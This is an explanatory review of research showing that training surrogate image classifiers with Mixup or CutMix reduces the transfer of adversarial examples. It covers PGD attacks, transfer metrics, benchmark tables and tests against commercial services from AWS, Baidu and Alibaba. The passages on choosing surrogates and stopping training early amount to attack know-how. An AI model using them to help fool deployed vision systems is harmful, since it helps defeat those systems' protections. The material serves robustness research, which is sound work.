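# Mixup and CutMix training of surrogate models and the drop in adversarial transfer

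## Transfer attacks and training on mixed images

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier assigns it the wrong class. Attackers usually make one by following the classifier's gradients, which requires its weights, but they seldom have the weights of a deployed system. They can instead train or download another model that does the same task, craft the altered image on that model, and submit it to the deployed system. This often works because a perturbation that fools one neural network has a fair chance of fooling another. This procedure is called a transfer attack, the attacker's model is the surrogate model, and the system under attack is the target model.

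How often a transfer attack works depends in part on how the attacker trained the surrogate. Two popular training methods, Mixup and CutMix, combine pairs of training images. Mixup blends the two images, and CutMix pastes a patch of one into the other. Both make a classifier slightly more accurate on ordinary images. But Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022), in *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, found that both also make it a worse surrogate, because the perturbations crafted on it fool other models less often. This seems odd, since one might expect a better classifier to have learned more of what other good classifiers have learned.

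### The attack

Take an image $x$ with true class $y$, and let $f$ be the surrogate. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do, so the attacker looks for a nearby image $x'$ on which the surrogate's loss is as high as possible:

$$\max_{x'} \ \ell(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The loss $\ell$ is normally the cross-entropy, which for a single true class is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that class. The constraint limits the change in each pixel value to at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. On a scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8.

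In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong class in advance and lowers the loss towards it. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer than untargeted ones. Zhang, Hu and colleagues crafted perturbations at 8/255 on a conventionally trained ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. 71.4% of the untargeted perturbations fooled a VGG-16, a convolutional network of a different design, compared with 32.7% of the targeted ones.

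The standard tool for the search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps. In one step the attacker

1. feeds the current perturbed image to the surrogate and computes the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel;
2. keeps only the sign of that derivative and moves every pixel by a fixed amount $s$ in the direction of the sign;
3. projects, which means that any pixel now further than $\epsilon$ from its original value goes back to the edge of the allowed range.

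As a formula, with $\Pi_\epsilon$ for the projection:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + s \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

Suppose a pixel starts at 120, the budget is 8/255 and the step is 2. The pixel may range from 112 to 128. If it is at 127 and its derivative is positive, the step takes it to 129 and the projection puts it back to 128. The step uses only the derivative's sign, so a pixel with a tiny derivative moves as far as one with a large derivative. The untargeted attack increases the loss, while the targeted attack decreases the loss computed with the chosen class in place of $y$.

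Step size and number of steps also matter. *Admix* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) used ten steps of 1.6/255 within a budget of 16/255, so a pixel reaches the limit of that budget only if all ten steps push it in the same direction.

Many attacks designed for transfer keep this loop but change the gradient used in it. Momentum attacks add a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each new one, which steadies the direction from step to step. Input-transformation attacks compute the gradient on altered copies of the image, such as randomly resized, shifted or rescaled ones, so that the perturbation depends less on one exact arrangement of pixels. AutoAttack combines several attacks, some that use gradients and some that do not. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran it to check that their conclusions did not depend on PGD.

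### Counting a transfer

The transfer rate is the share of perturbed images crafted on the surrogate that the target misclassifies or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the chosen class. Wang and colleagues define their success rates this way. This definition slightly overstates the attack's effect because it counts as successes images that the target would have got wrong anyway.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an untargeted transfer succeeds only if both models classify the clean image correctly and both misclassify the perturbed one. Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 images and the target misclassifies 700 of them. Counting all 700 gives a transfer rate of 70%. If the target had also misclassified the clean versions of 40 of those images, and another 30 did not fool the surrogate, the strict rate is 63%. For a target that is 95% accurate on clean images,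 its existing mistakes can add at most five percentage points to the simple count. That matters little when the transfer rate is 80%, but when the rate is 6%, those mistakes could account for most of it.

The surrogate fooling rate, the share of perturbed images that fool the surrogate itself, should be reported in a separate column, because even a perfect rate guarantees little about transfer to other models. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a momentum attack on Inception-v3 fooled that network every time. The same images fooled the closely related Inception-v4 43.6% of the time, a ResNet-101 35.7% of the time, and an Inception-ResNet trained on adversarial examples to resist attacks 6.2% of the time.

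The surrogate fooling rate also does little to distinguish good surrogates from bad ones. Across the many surrogates that Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained, its correlation with the transfer rate was between −0.16 and 0.20, depending on the target and the budget. This is probably partly because their attacks nearly always succeeded on the surrogate, so the fooling rate varied little.

When a surrogate is trained with Mixup or CutMix, a low transfer rate could mean that the attack has trouble with the surrogate itself, for example because the surrogate's gradients are a poor guide even to its own mistakes. It could also mean that the attack succeeds on the surrogate but produces perturbations that exploit something peculiar to it. Distinguishing these cases requires the attack's success rate on the surrogate as well as the transfer rate.

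### Mixup and CutMix

Standard training shows the network one image at a time with a one-hot label, a list of class probabilities with a 1 for the true class and 0 everywhere else. Mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced, replaces the image and the label with weighted averages over two training examples:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

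Let $x_i$ be an image of a cat, $x_j$ an image of a dog, and the weight $\lambda$ 0.7. A pixel with value 200 in the cat image and 100 in the dog image becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. Mixing every pixel this way produces what looks like a cat photograph with a faint dog showing through. The label becomes 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. The cross-entropy on this example is lowest when the network outputs exactly those probabilities, so training penalises it for giving either animal a probability near 1.

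CutMix keeps the label rule and changes how the images combine:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_i + (1 - M) \odot x_j$$

Here $M$ is a mask the size of the image, with 0 inside a randomly placed rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The weight $\lambda$ is now the share of the area that the first image keeps. On a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels, a weight of 0.7 means the patch covers about 30% of the 1,024 pixels, for example 17 by 18 (306 pixels). The pixel from the example takes the dog's value, 100, if it falls inside the rectangle and keeps the cat's value, 200, if it doesn't, so it never takes the blended value of 170. The label is again 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog (0.701 and 0.299 by exact pixel count), whether the patch shows the dog's face or a piece of lawn.

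Two easily confused settings control the amount of mixing in training. One is the distribution from which $\lambda$ is drawn. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues use a Beta distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with both parameters equal to $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, their choice for CIFAR, every weight is equally likely. At $\alpha = 0.2$, which they used for ResNets on ImageNet (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes), most mixed images are barely mixed, because about two draws in three give one of the images at least 90% of the weight, compared with one in five at $\alpha = 1$. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, Mixup approaches standard training.

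The other setting is the mixing rate $p$, the probability that a training sample is mixed. The original Mixup procedure has no such setting, since it mixes every batch. Zhang, Hu and colleagues added it to vary the amount of mixing. They fixed $\alpha$ at 1 for both methods and trained surrogates at $p$ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With $\alpha = 1$ the mixing weights are uniformly distributed, so the lesser image in a pair has an average weight of 0.25. Its average share of the label over the whole training set is therefore 2.5% at $p = 0.1$ and 22.5% at $p = 0.9$, or effectively slightly less, because the two images sometimes belong to the same class. Even at $p = 0.1$ the network regularly trains on ambiguous examples, though nine in ten of its training images are unmixed.

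### Why practitioners mix

Practitioners train on mixed images mostly to improve accuracy. In the 2017 experiments, Mixup cut the error of a ResNet-18 variant from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the gain was larger with longer training. Mixup lowered the error of a ResNet-50 from 23.5% to 23.3% with 90 passes through the data, and from 23.6% to 22.1% with 200. *CutMix* (2019) reports larger gains on ImageNet, of 2.28 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 1.70 for ResNet-101.

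The argument for Mixup is that it pushes the network to behave linearly between training examples, which reduces erratic predictions away from those examples and makes single images harder to memorise. Consistent with this, when a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training labels were replaced with random ones, standard training ended at 16.6% test error, while Mixup with a strong setting of $\alpha = 8$ ended at 6.4%. Mixing only images of the same class did not bring the accuracy gains, so the benefit seems to require mixing images from different classes.

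A second reason to train on mixed images is calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, its predictions with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Labels such as 0.7 and 0.3 plausibly discourage overconfidence, but the early evidence was thin. The 2017 paper claims a "smoother estimate of uncertainty" but supports this only with a picture of a two-class toy problem and doesn't measure calibration. *CutMix* also lists better uncertainty estimates among its benefits.

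Zhang, Cisse and colleagues also claimed that Mixup increases robustness to adversarial examples. That claim is about attacks on the network trained with Mixup. It doesn't imply that the network is a better or worse surrogate, which depends on how well attacks computed from its gradients work against other models.

Mixing has also become a default, so attackers who download a public model to use as a surrogate can get its effects without choosing it. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, are hard to train from scratch, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues observed in 2023 that developers routinely pre-train them on very large datasets and then fine-tune them with strong augmentation. The two standard transformers they took from timm, a widely used public library of image models, had been fine-tuned with Mixup and a set of random image distortions.

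### Mixing in training and mixing in the attack

Yang and colleagues divide a transfer attack into three stages: training the surrogate, generating the perturbed images on it, and attacking the target with them. Images can be mixed in either of the first two stages, and papers use similar terms for both. Mixing in the first stage changes the surrogate's weights, and therefore the gradients an attacker computes from it. Mixing in the second changes only the inputs on which the attacker computes gradients. Wang and colleagues' Admix, for example, adds a faint portion of other images at each step of the attack, which raises the transfer rate. The drop in transfer from Mixup and CutMix comes from mixing in the first stage. To isolate it, an experimenter trains one surrogate on mixed images and another of the same architecture by standard training, runs the same attack on both with the same budget,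 and compares how often the resulting images fool the same targets.

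## How much transfer falls when a ResNet surrogate is trained with Mixup or CutMix

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran this comparison in two experiments. In the first, they trained ResNet-18 surrogates from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. In the second, they took a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify ImageNet and fine-tuned it for 50 epochs on 224 by 224 pixel images from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They kept the architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule the same within each experiment, so a surrogate trained with Mixup or CutMix differs from its baseline only in the mixing.

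Each surrogate was trained three times from different random seeds. PGD perturbations were crafted on it at budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, then tested on four targets per dataset. The targets were a ResNet-50, a VGG-16, an Inception-v3 and a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, and a VGG-16, a DenseNet-121, a MobileNetV2 and an Xception on ImageNette. No target has the same architecture as its surrogate, although the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 is a deeper network from the same family as the ResNet-18. All the targets had standard training, so these results do not cover targets trained on mixed images.

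### CIFAR-10

The table gives transfer rates for untargeted attacks at 8/255, averaged over the three seeds, and each surrogate's accuracy on clean test images. All figures are percentages.

| Surrogate's training | Clean accuracy | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.40 | 79.9 | 71.4 | 80.1 | 93.0 |
| Mixup, p = 0.1 | 95.04 | 57.1 | 49.1 | 59.2 | 74.0 |
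| Mixup, p = 0.9 | 96.13 | 31.3 | 27.6 | 34.5 | 40.7 |
| CutMix, p = 0.1 | 95.45 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 45.6 | 62.8 |
| CutMix, p = 0.9 | 95.93 | 19.5 | 15.7 | 18.7 | 22.6 |

Against VGG-16, heavy Mixup cuts the transfer rate from 71.4% to 27.6%, and heavy CutMix cuts it to 15.7%. The drop is largest against DenseNet-121, the easiest of the four targets to fool. The standard surrogate's perturbations fool it 93.0% of the time, while the heavy CutMix surrogate's fool it only 22.6% of the time, a drop of 70 percentage points. The choice of random seed can't account for these differences, because even the smallest drop, for light Mixup against DenseNet-121, is 19 points, and the error bars in these columns are never wider than 3.6 points either way.

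Mixup and CutMix raise clean accuracy even though they reduce transfer. Heavy Mixup raises accuracy from 94.40% to 96.13%, which removes almost a third of the test errors. The accuracies come from a single seed, so the 0.2-point gap between heavy Mixup and heavy CutMix means little. The gain over standard training is several times larger and is consistent with the gains reported in the original Mixup and CutMix papers.

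Heavy Mixup and CutMix reduce transfer by a larger proportion at smaller perturbation budgets. Averaged over the four targets, the standard surrogate's transfer rate is 55.2% at 4/255, 81.1% at 8/255 and 93.8% at 16/255. With heavy Mixup, the rates are 19.1%, 33.5% and 54.1%, which is about a third of the baseline at the smallest budget and more than half at the largest. With heavy CutMix, the rate is about a quarter of the baseline at the smallest budget and a third at the largest. The relative gap narrows partly because the standard surrogate's rate approaches the 100% ceiling.

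Quadrupling the perturbation budget doesn't make up for the transfer lost to heavy CutMix. Perturbations from the heavy CutMix surrogate at 16/255 fool the targets 28.6% to 34.3% of the time, whereas those from the standard surrogate at 4/255 fool them 42.3% to 70.7% of the time. Heavy Mixup at 16/255 performs about as well as standard training at 4/255. Light Mixup, which mixes one training sample in ten, does slightly better at 8/255 than standard training does at 4/255, so an attacker using it needs almost twice the budget to match standard training.

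Transfer falls more for targeted attacks. At 8/255, perturbations from the standard surrogate make the target model predict the chosen class 46.1% of the time, again averaged over the four targets. With Mixup, that rate falls to 21.2% at p = 0.1 and 7.4% at p = 0.9. With CutMix, it falls to 12.9% and 3.0% at the same values of p. At 16/255, the rate is still only 4.3% for CutMix at p = 0.9, compared with 63.7% for standard training.

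### ImageNette

The baseline is lower on ImageNette because transfer from the fine-tuned ResNet-50 is harder. The rates below are percentages averaged over the four targets. The first three columns of rates are for untargeted attacks.

| Surrogate's training | Clean accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.74 | 11.3 | 27.1 | 59.1 | 33.3 |
| Mixup, p = 0.1 | 97.10 | 9.1 | 17.5 | 41.2 | 14.7 |
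| Mixup, p = 0.9 | 97.58 | 6.1 | 9.9 | 25.4 | 3.0 |
| CutMix, p = 0.1 | 97.10 | 7.9 | 13.8 | 32.4 | 6.1 |
| CutMix, p = 0.9 | 97.73 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 16.6 | 2.0 |

The column for 16/255 is the most informative because the standard surrogate's attacks transfer well at that budget. Heavy Mixup removes 57% of that transfer and heavy CutMix removes 72%. At 4/255 the rates are so low that variation between seeds obscures the smaller differences. For example, light Mixup transfers to MobileNetV2 7.2% of the time, compared with 7.6% for standard training, with error bars of about half a percentage point on each. The drop from 17.5% to 12.7% on DenseNet-121 at the same budget is well outside the error bars.

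These surrogates were all fine-tuned from an ImageNet classifier that had already been trained on the ten ImageNette classes. Using mixed images only during fine-tuning still cut transfer at 16/255 by more than half. Starting from a good pre-trained model therefore doesn't prevent the drop in transfer if later training includes heavy mixing.

Surrogates trained with Mixup or CutMix have a lower average transfer rate than their baselines in all 192 comparisons, which cover both datasets, four targets on each, three budgets, both kinds of attack and two mixing rates for each method. Their transfer rates are also lower when AutoAttack replaces PGD, though the gaps on CIFAR-10 are smaller.

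### The effect of the mixing rate

In every case that Zhang, Hu and colleagues report, transfer is lower at a mixing rate of p = 0.9 than at p = 0.1 for both Mixup and CutMix. At the same mixing rate, transfer is lower with CutMix than with Mixup, except in two targeted results on ImageNette where both are below 1%.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, light mixing leaves nine in ten training samples as ordinary images but still causes roughly half as large a drop in transfer as heavy mixing. On average, light Mixup lowers transfer by 21 points and heavy Mixup by 48, while light CutMix lowers it by 33 and heavy CutMix by 62. The PGD results cover only the two ends of the range, but the AutoAttack results at p = 0.5 fall between them, closer to those at p = 0.9.

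Even a rate of 0.1 exposes the network to a lot of mixing. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 200 passes make ten million presentations, of which about one million are mixed. Each image appears in mixed form about twenty times, usually with a different partner and weight. The study tested no rates between 0 and 0.1, so it is unclear whether a rate of 0.01 would already reduce transfer.

Light mixing is a poor compromise for an attacker who also cares about accuracy. On CIFAR-10, light Mixup raises clean accuracy by 0.64 points but lowers transfer to VGG-16 by 22.3 points. Light CutMix raises accuracy by about one point but lowers transfer by 33.8 points.

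### A smaller drop on full ImageNet

Yang and colleagues independently found the same effect, which they called surprising, while testing the idea that surrogates should learn from another model's output probabilities. As a control, they trained ResNet-18 surrogates on ImageNet with ordinary Mixup and CutMix, including the mixed labels, and compared them with a ResNet-18 from standard training.

Their attack was stronger than plain PGD. It took ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 16/255 and combined momentum, random input transformations at every step, gradient smoothing with a 7 by 7 kernel, and another method that transforms the gradient. They ran it on 1,000 images against nine public models. Three were ordinary Inception-type networks, and the other six had some defence, such as training on adversarial examples, a denoising network in front of the classifier, or random resizing and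 padding of the input.

The table gives averages of their transfer rates, in per cent.

| Surrogate's training | Three ordinary targets | Six defended targets | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.5 | 53.4 | 60.4 |
| Mixup | 70.8 | 44.9 | 53.5 |
| CutMix | 66.1 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

Both methods lowered the transfer rate on all nine targets. The smallest drop was 3.3 points, for Mixup against Inception-v4, and the largest was 12.4 points, for Mixup against one of the defended models. Yang and colleagues give one figure per surrogate and target, with no spread over training runs. A drop of three points on 1,000 images could be partly noise, especially since different seeds moved the transfer rates of the CIFAR-10 surrogates by a few points. The consistent direction of the nine differences for both methods is stronger evidence than the size of any one of them, although the nine aren't independent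 because they all come from the same pair of surrogates.

Mixup reduced transfer by 3.7 points on the ordinary targets and 8.5 points on the defended ones, while CutMix reduced it by about 8.4 points on each group. The ordinary targets are more similar to those in the other study, so the two studies differ on Mixup even more than the nine-target average suggests.

Mixup removes 11% of the baseline transfer here and CutMix removes 14%, while heavy mixing on ImageNette at the same budget removes 57% and 72%, respectively. Milder mixing doesn't explain the smaller drops, because Yang and colleagues mix every sample and draw the weight uniformly between 0 and 1, which is slightly heavier mixing than p = 0.9.

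Neither the perturbation budget nor the starting transfer rate explains why heavy Mixup reduces transfer much more on ImageNette than on ImageNet. At 16/255, the standard surrogate's transfer rate is 59.1% on ImageNette and 60.4% on ImageNet, but heavy Mixup lowers these rates to 25.4% and 53.5%. The remaining possible explanations are the attack, the data and how the surrogates were trained, all of which differ between the two results.

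The choice of attack could plausibly explain the difference. Momentum and input transformations are meant to keep a perturbation from depending too closely on one surrogate, so they may restore some of the transfer lost to mixing. With the standard ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the average transfer rate over the nine targets was 40.0% with a momentum attack alone and 60.4% with the full combination. But Yang and colleagues attacked the Mixup and CutMix surrogates only with the full combination, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues, in their ResNet experiments, tested momentum and input transformations only on surrogates trained without mixing. Running plain PGD on the ImageNet surrogates would show how much of the difference comes from the attack. If the drop then grew to 30 points or more, that would mean the stronger attack offsets most of the loss caused by mixing.

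The size of the drop may also depend on the dataset. A network trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes with standard training is almost certain about nearly every training image. Yang and colleagues note that a standard classifier's output stays further from a one-hot label on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, including dozens of similar dog breeds. Mixed labels push the network away from near-certainty, so they probably change it more on CIFAR-10 or ImageNette than on full ImageNet. This is a conjecture, because neither study varied the number of classes while keeping the rest fixed.

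On full ImageNet, the best available estimate is that training the surrogate with Mixup or CutMix lowers transfer by around seven or eight points when the attack is strong. The much larger drops come from ten-class problems and simpler attacks, so they are not good estimates of the general effect.

### Better generalization and better transfer

These results bear on a dispute about what makes a good surrogate. Wang and Farnia (2022) argued in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that surrogates that generalize better yield more transferable perturbations. This is plausible because other networks are likely to use features that work on unseen images.

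According to Zhang, Hu and colleagues, Wang and Farnia's evidence came from spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer of a network can stretch its input. Surrogates trained this way generalized and transferred better. But limiting the stretch also limits how fast the network's output can change when the pixels change, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that this smoother response is what helps the attack. On their account, generalization and transfer improve together under spectral normalization because both improvements have the same cause.

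Across the five CIFAR-10 surrogates in the first table, transfer to VGG-16 tends to fall as clean accuracy rises, with a correlation of about −0.95. This is enough to rule out the claim that better generalization always brings better transfer, but five surrogates from two related methods are too few to show that accuracy harms transfer in general.

Accuracy does have a small direct benefit, and its size can be worked out. Under the strict definition of transfer, an attempt can fail in four ways, because either model may misclassify the clean image and either may withstand the perturbation. The chance of success is therefore at least one minus the sum of the four failure probabilities:

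$$P(\text{transfer}) \ \ge\ 1 - \gamma_F - \gamma_G - \alpha - P(\text{target correct on } x')$$

Here $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_G$ are the clean error rates of the surrogate and the target, and $\alpha$ is an upper limit on the share of perturbed images that the surrogate still classifies correctly. Heavy Mixup lowers $\gamma_F$ from 5.60% to 3.87%, which raises this lower bound by 1.7 points if nothing else changes, but transfer to VGG-16 falls by 43.8 points with the same change in training. Among surrogates that are all reasonably accurate, further gains in accuracy directly improve transfer very little, and any larger benefit would have to come through the perturbations.

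Zhang, Hu and colleagues also computed the correlation between clean accuracy and transfer rate across all their surrogates, separately for each target and budget. The correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.29. For all eight targets, they were slightly positive at a budget of 4/255 and slightly negative at 16/255. Even where the correlation was strongest, accuracy accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in transfer rate.

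The near-zero correlations pool training methods that affect accuracy and transfer differently. Sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 95.20% and transfer to VGG-16 at 8/255 to 94.1%. A penalty on the size of the input gradient lowered accuracy to 92.76% and raised transfer to 93.2%. With Mixup and CutMix, accuracy rises and transfer falls. These relationships largely cancel when pooled, so the near-zero figures don't show that accuracy and transfer are unrelated under every method. They do show that accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between methods. Light Mixup and sharpness-aware minimization have nearly the same clean accuracy, 95.04% and 95.20%, but their adversarial examples transfer to VGG-16 49.1% and 94.1% of the time.

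The range of accuracies is also narrow, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues deliberately chose the strength of the gradient penalties to keep accuracy above 90%. Their correlations therefore don't show how well attacks transfer from a surrogate that classifies badly.

Their other measure of generalization, the gap between training and test accuracy, is less informative than it seems. On CIFAR-10, every surrogate in the first table reaches at least 99.99% training accuracy, so the gap is essentially the test error. On ImageNette, the heavy Mixup surrogate has 84.23% training accuracy and 97.58% test accuracy, a gap of −13 points. A classifier is unlikely to do that much worse on clean images it has trained on than on new ones. More likely, the training accuracy was measured on mixed images, which are harder to classify. If so, the gap isn't comparable with the standard surrogate's. The test accuracies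 are enough to make the case against Wang and Farnia's general claim.

### Undertrained surrogates

Higher surrogate accuracy can also come with lower transfer when training involves no mixing. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained networks of five architectures on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs and saved the weights after each one. They crafted perturbations on intermediate versions and on the version with the lowest validation loss, which a practitioner would normally keep. They call a version undertrained if it comes earlier in training than that one and has a higher validation loss.

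The undertrained versions were better surrogates. With a ResNet-18 surrogate, a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (just under 13/255) and an iterative attack much like PGD, the fully trained version fooled the five targets 64.6% to 78.4% of the time, and the best undertrained version 94.4% to 97.9%. These rates include the roughly 5% of images that the targets misclassify without an attack, but that affects both versions equally.

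Miller and Vosoughi picked the best version after seeing how well its perturbations transferred, which slightly inflates the result. However, the best stopping point was nearly the same for every target, so an attacker could find it by testing on their own models. On ImageNet, the benefit of stopping early was smaller but appeared for four of the five surrogate architectures. The exception was MobileNetV2, whose early and final versions barely differed. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, stopping early raised the rate against GoogLeNet from 69.3% to 81.8%.

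A network needs to learn the task reasonably well before its perturbations transfer, but further training can then make it a better classifier and a worse surrogate. Transfer improved sharply around the thirtieth epoch, when the learning rate was cut by a factor of ten, and declined as training continued. It is less clear how much accuracy the attacker loses by stopping early, because undertrained versions are defined by validation loss, which doesn't always change with accuracy.

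Mixup reduces transfer on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even though it is a standard way to reduce overfitting and keeps the network from settling on near-certain answers. Miller and Vosoughi chose undertraining because they expected a surrogate that had overfitted less to have a simpler decision boundary, with fewer quirks for the attack to exploit. By that reasoning Mixup should also help, so reducing overfitting can't be enough to make a good surrogate. An explanation of the drop has to identify something that mixing changes and undertraining doesn't.

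## Whether the drop holds for other surrogates and other targets

Zhang, Hu et al. and Yang et al. both measured the drop with ResNet surrogates and convolutional targets. In a real attack, the surrogate, the target or both could be vision transformers downloaded from a public library. The target's developers may also have used Mixup or CutMix, in which case a surrogate trained the same way might be a better match. The evidence is good across convolutional targets, limited but fairly clear for targets trained on mixed images, and weak for surrogates other than ResNets.

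### Other target architectures

The proportion of transfer lost varies little across convolutional target architectures. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a surrogate trained with heavy Mixup has 39% to 44% of the standard surrogate's transfer rate, depending on the target, and one trained with heavy CutMix has 22% to 24%.

The spread is wider on ImageNette. At 16/255, the surrogate keeps 36% to 49% of the baseline transfer with heavy Mixup and 22% to 34% with heavy CutMix. It still loses at least half of its transfer to each of VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and Xception, even though their designs are quite different. An attacker targeting an unfamiliar convolutional network can expect a similar loss if the attack and data are similar.

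Transformers differ more from the surrogates, and neither study attacked one with its Mixup and CutMix surrogates. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, reports how well perturbations from convolutional networks work on transformers in general. In one test, perturbations crafted on four convolutional networks at once fooled each of those networks more than 99% of the time. The same attack fooled a plain vision transformer (ViT) 32.2% of the time. It fooled PiT, Swin and Visformer, three later models that also use transformer layers, 52.6%, 65.3% and 67.5% of the time, respectively.

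The baseline for transformer targets is therefore lower and varies by a factor of two. A low baseline leaves fewer percentage points to lose, but the proportion lost could be larger or smaller than for convolutional targets, or the same. Measuring that proportion would only require testing the existing ResNet surrogates' perturbations on a few public transformers.

### Targets trained on mixed images

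If transfer falls because mixing makes the surrogate unlike its targets, a surrogate trained with CutMix should transfer well to a target also trained with CutMix. The drop would then be a problem only for attackers who guess the target's training wrongly.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained VGG-16 targets in several ways and attacked each from two ResNet-18 surrogates, one with standard training and one trained by the same method as the target. Besides Mixup and CutMix, the methods included Cutout, which blanks out a random region of the image without changing the label, and adversarial training, which uses adversarially perturbed images as training data. The table gives transfer rates in per cent.

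| Target's training | Untargeted, standard surrogate | Untargeted, matching surrogate | Targeted, standard surrogate | Targeted, matching surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 79.49 | 54.57 | 42.42 | 14.20 |
| Mixup | 69.25 | 54.43 | 37.46 | 15.81 |
| Cutout | 76.33 | 79.11 | 38.80 | 32.91 |
| Adversarial training, mild | 51.33 | 76.96 | 20.18 | 43.01 |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 22.49 | 69.56 | 4.83 | 35.54 |

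Mixup and CutMix surrogates transfer worse than the standard surrogate even when the target was trained with the same augmentation. Against the CutMix-trained target, the CutMix surrogate's success rate is 25 points lower than the standard surrogate's in the untargeted attack and a third of it in the targeted attack. Against the Mixup-trained target, the Mixup surrogate's success rate is 15 points lower than the standard surrogate's in the untargeted attack and less than half of it in the targeted attack.

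Training the surrogate the same way as the target can help transfer a great deal. Against the more strongly adversarially trained target, the matching surrogate triples the untargeted transfer rate. Mixup and CutMix surrogates still transfer poorly to matching targets, even though their input gradients align with the targets' at least as well as the standard surrogate's do. Mixing must therefore reduce transfer in some other way that matching the training doesn't correct.

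Zhang, Hu and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget or the mixing rate for this experiment. The budget was probably 8/255, judging by another surrogate that appears both here and in their main results. They trained it with sharpness-aware minimization and a penalty on how fast the network's outputs change with the pixels. In the main results, its targeted transfer rate against a VGG-16 with standard training is 32.9% at 4/255, 77.6% at 8/255 and 97.5% at 16/255. In this experiment, its rates against the CutMix-trained and Mixup-trained VGG-16s are 83.56% and 75.06%, which fit only the 8/255 budget.

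If the perturbation budget was 8/255, training the surrogate and target with the same augmentation recovers part of the lost transfer. CutMix surrogates fool a VGG-16 with standard training 37.6% of the time at a mixing rate of 0.1 and 15.7% at 0.9, so 54.57% against a CutMix-trained VGG-16 is an improvement of at least 17 points. Perhaps eight of those points arise because the CutMix-trained target is easier to fool in general, since the standard surrogate also fools it more often (79.49%, compared with 71.4%). For Mixup, the improvement is about 5 points if the surrogate had light mixing and 27 if it had heavy mixing, but the mixing rate is unknown.

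A surrogate trained on unmixed images is the better choice for an attacker, even one who knows that the target was trained with CutMix. Mixing also gives the target's developers little protection. The standard surrogate fools the VGG-16 trained with Mixup about as often as the VGG-16 trained without mixing, and it fools the one trained with CutMix somewhat more often.

The experiment used one surrogate architecture, one target architecture and one small dataset, and its results have no error bars. Different seeds moved the transfer rates by only a few points in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, so the much larger gaps of 15 and 25 points here are probably in the right direction. The experiment also tested only matching pairs, so there is no transfer rate for a Mixup surrogate against a CutMix-trained target, or the reverse.

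### Commercial image-recognition services

Commercial services are a useful test of whether the drop extends beyond public models, because the attacker doesn't know their architecture or training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues sent images crafted on their ImageNette surrogates to three such services, run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba. They describe the surrogates' augmentation as strong but don't give the mixing rate.

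At 16/255, untargeted attacks from the standard surrogate succeeded 39.8% of the time on average over the three services, compared with 28.1% with Mixup and 25.0% with CutMix. At 8/255 the averages were 19.3%, 13.8% and 13.3%. The drop therefore appears on real services too, but it is smaller. The relative drop at 16/255 is about 30% with Mixup and 37% with CutMix, compared with 57% and 72% for heavy mixing against the four public ImageNette targets.

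The drop differed greatly between the services included in the average. At 16/255, the rate on Baidu's service fell from 53.8% to 39.6% with Mixup and to 35.0% with CutMix. On AWS's service, it fell from 13.4% to 10.8% with either method. All the published rates are multiples of 0.2%, which would fit 500 images per test. If so, the drop on AWS's service is only 13 images and could easily be chance. The drop on Baidu's service with Mixup is 71 images, which is too large to be chance.

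The drop may be smaller here partly because of how successes are counted. A service returns several labels with confidence scores, rather than one class from a fixed list, and these labels are often broader or narrower than the attacker's classes, such as "sport" for a baseball. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the code of an earlier study of such services, which handles this with a hand-made list of the labels that count as correct for each class. An untargeted attack succeeds if none of those labels scores above a threshold, which the earlier study set at 50% for AWS and 10% for Baidu and Alibaba.

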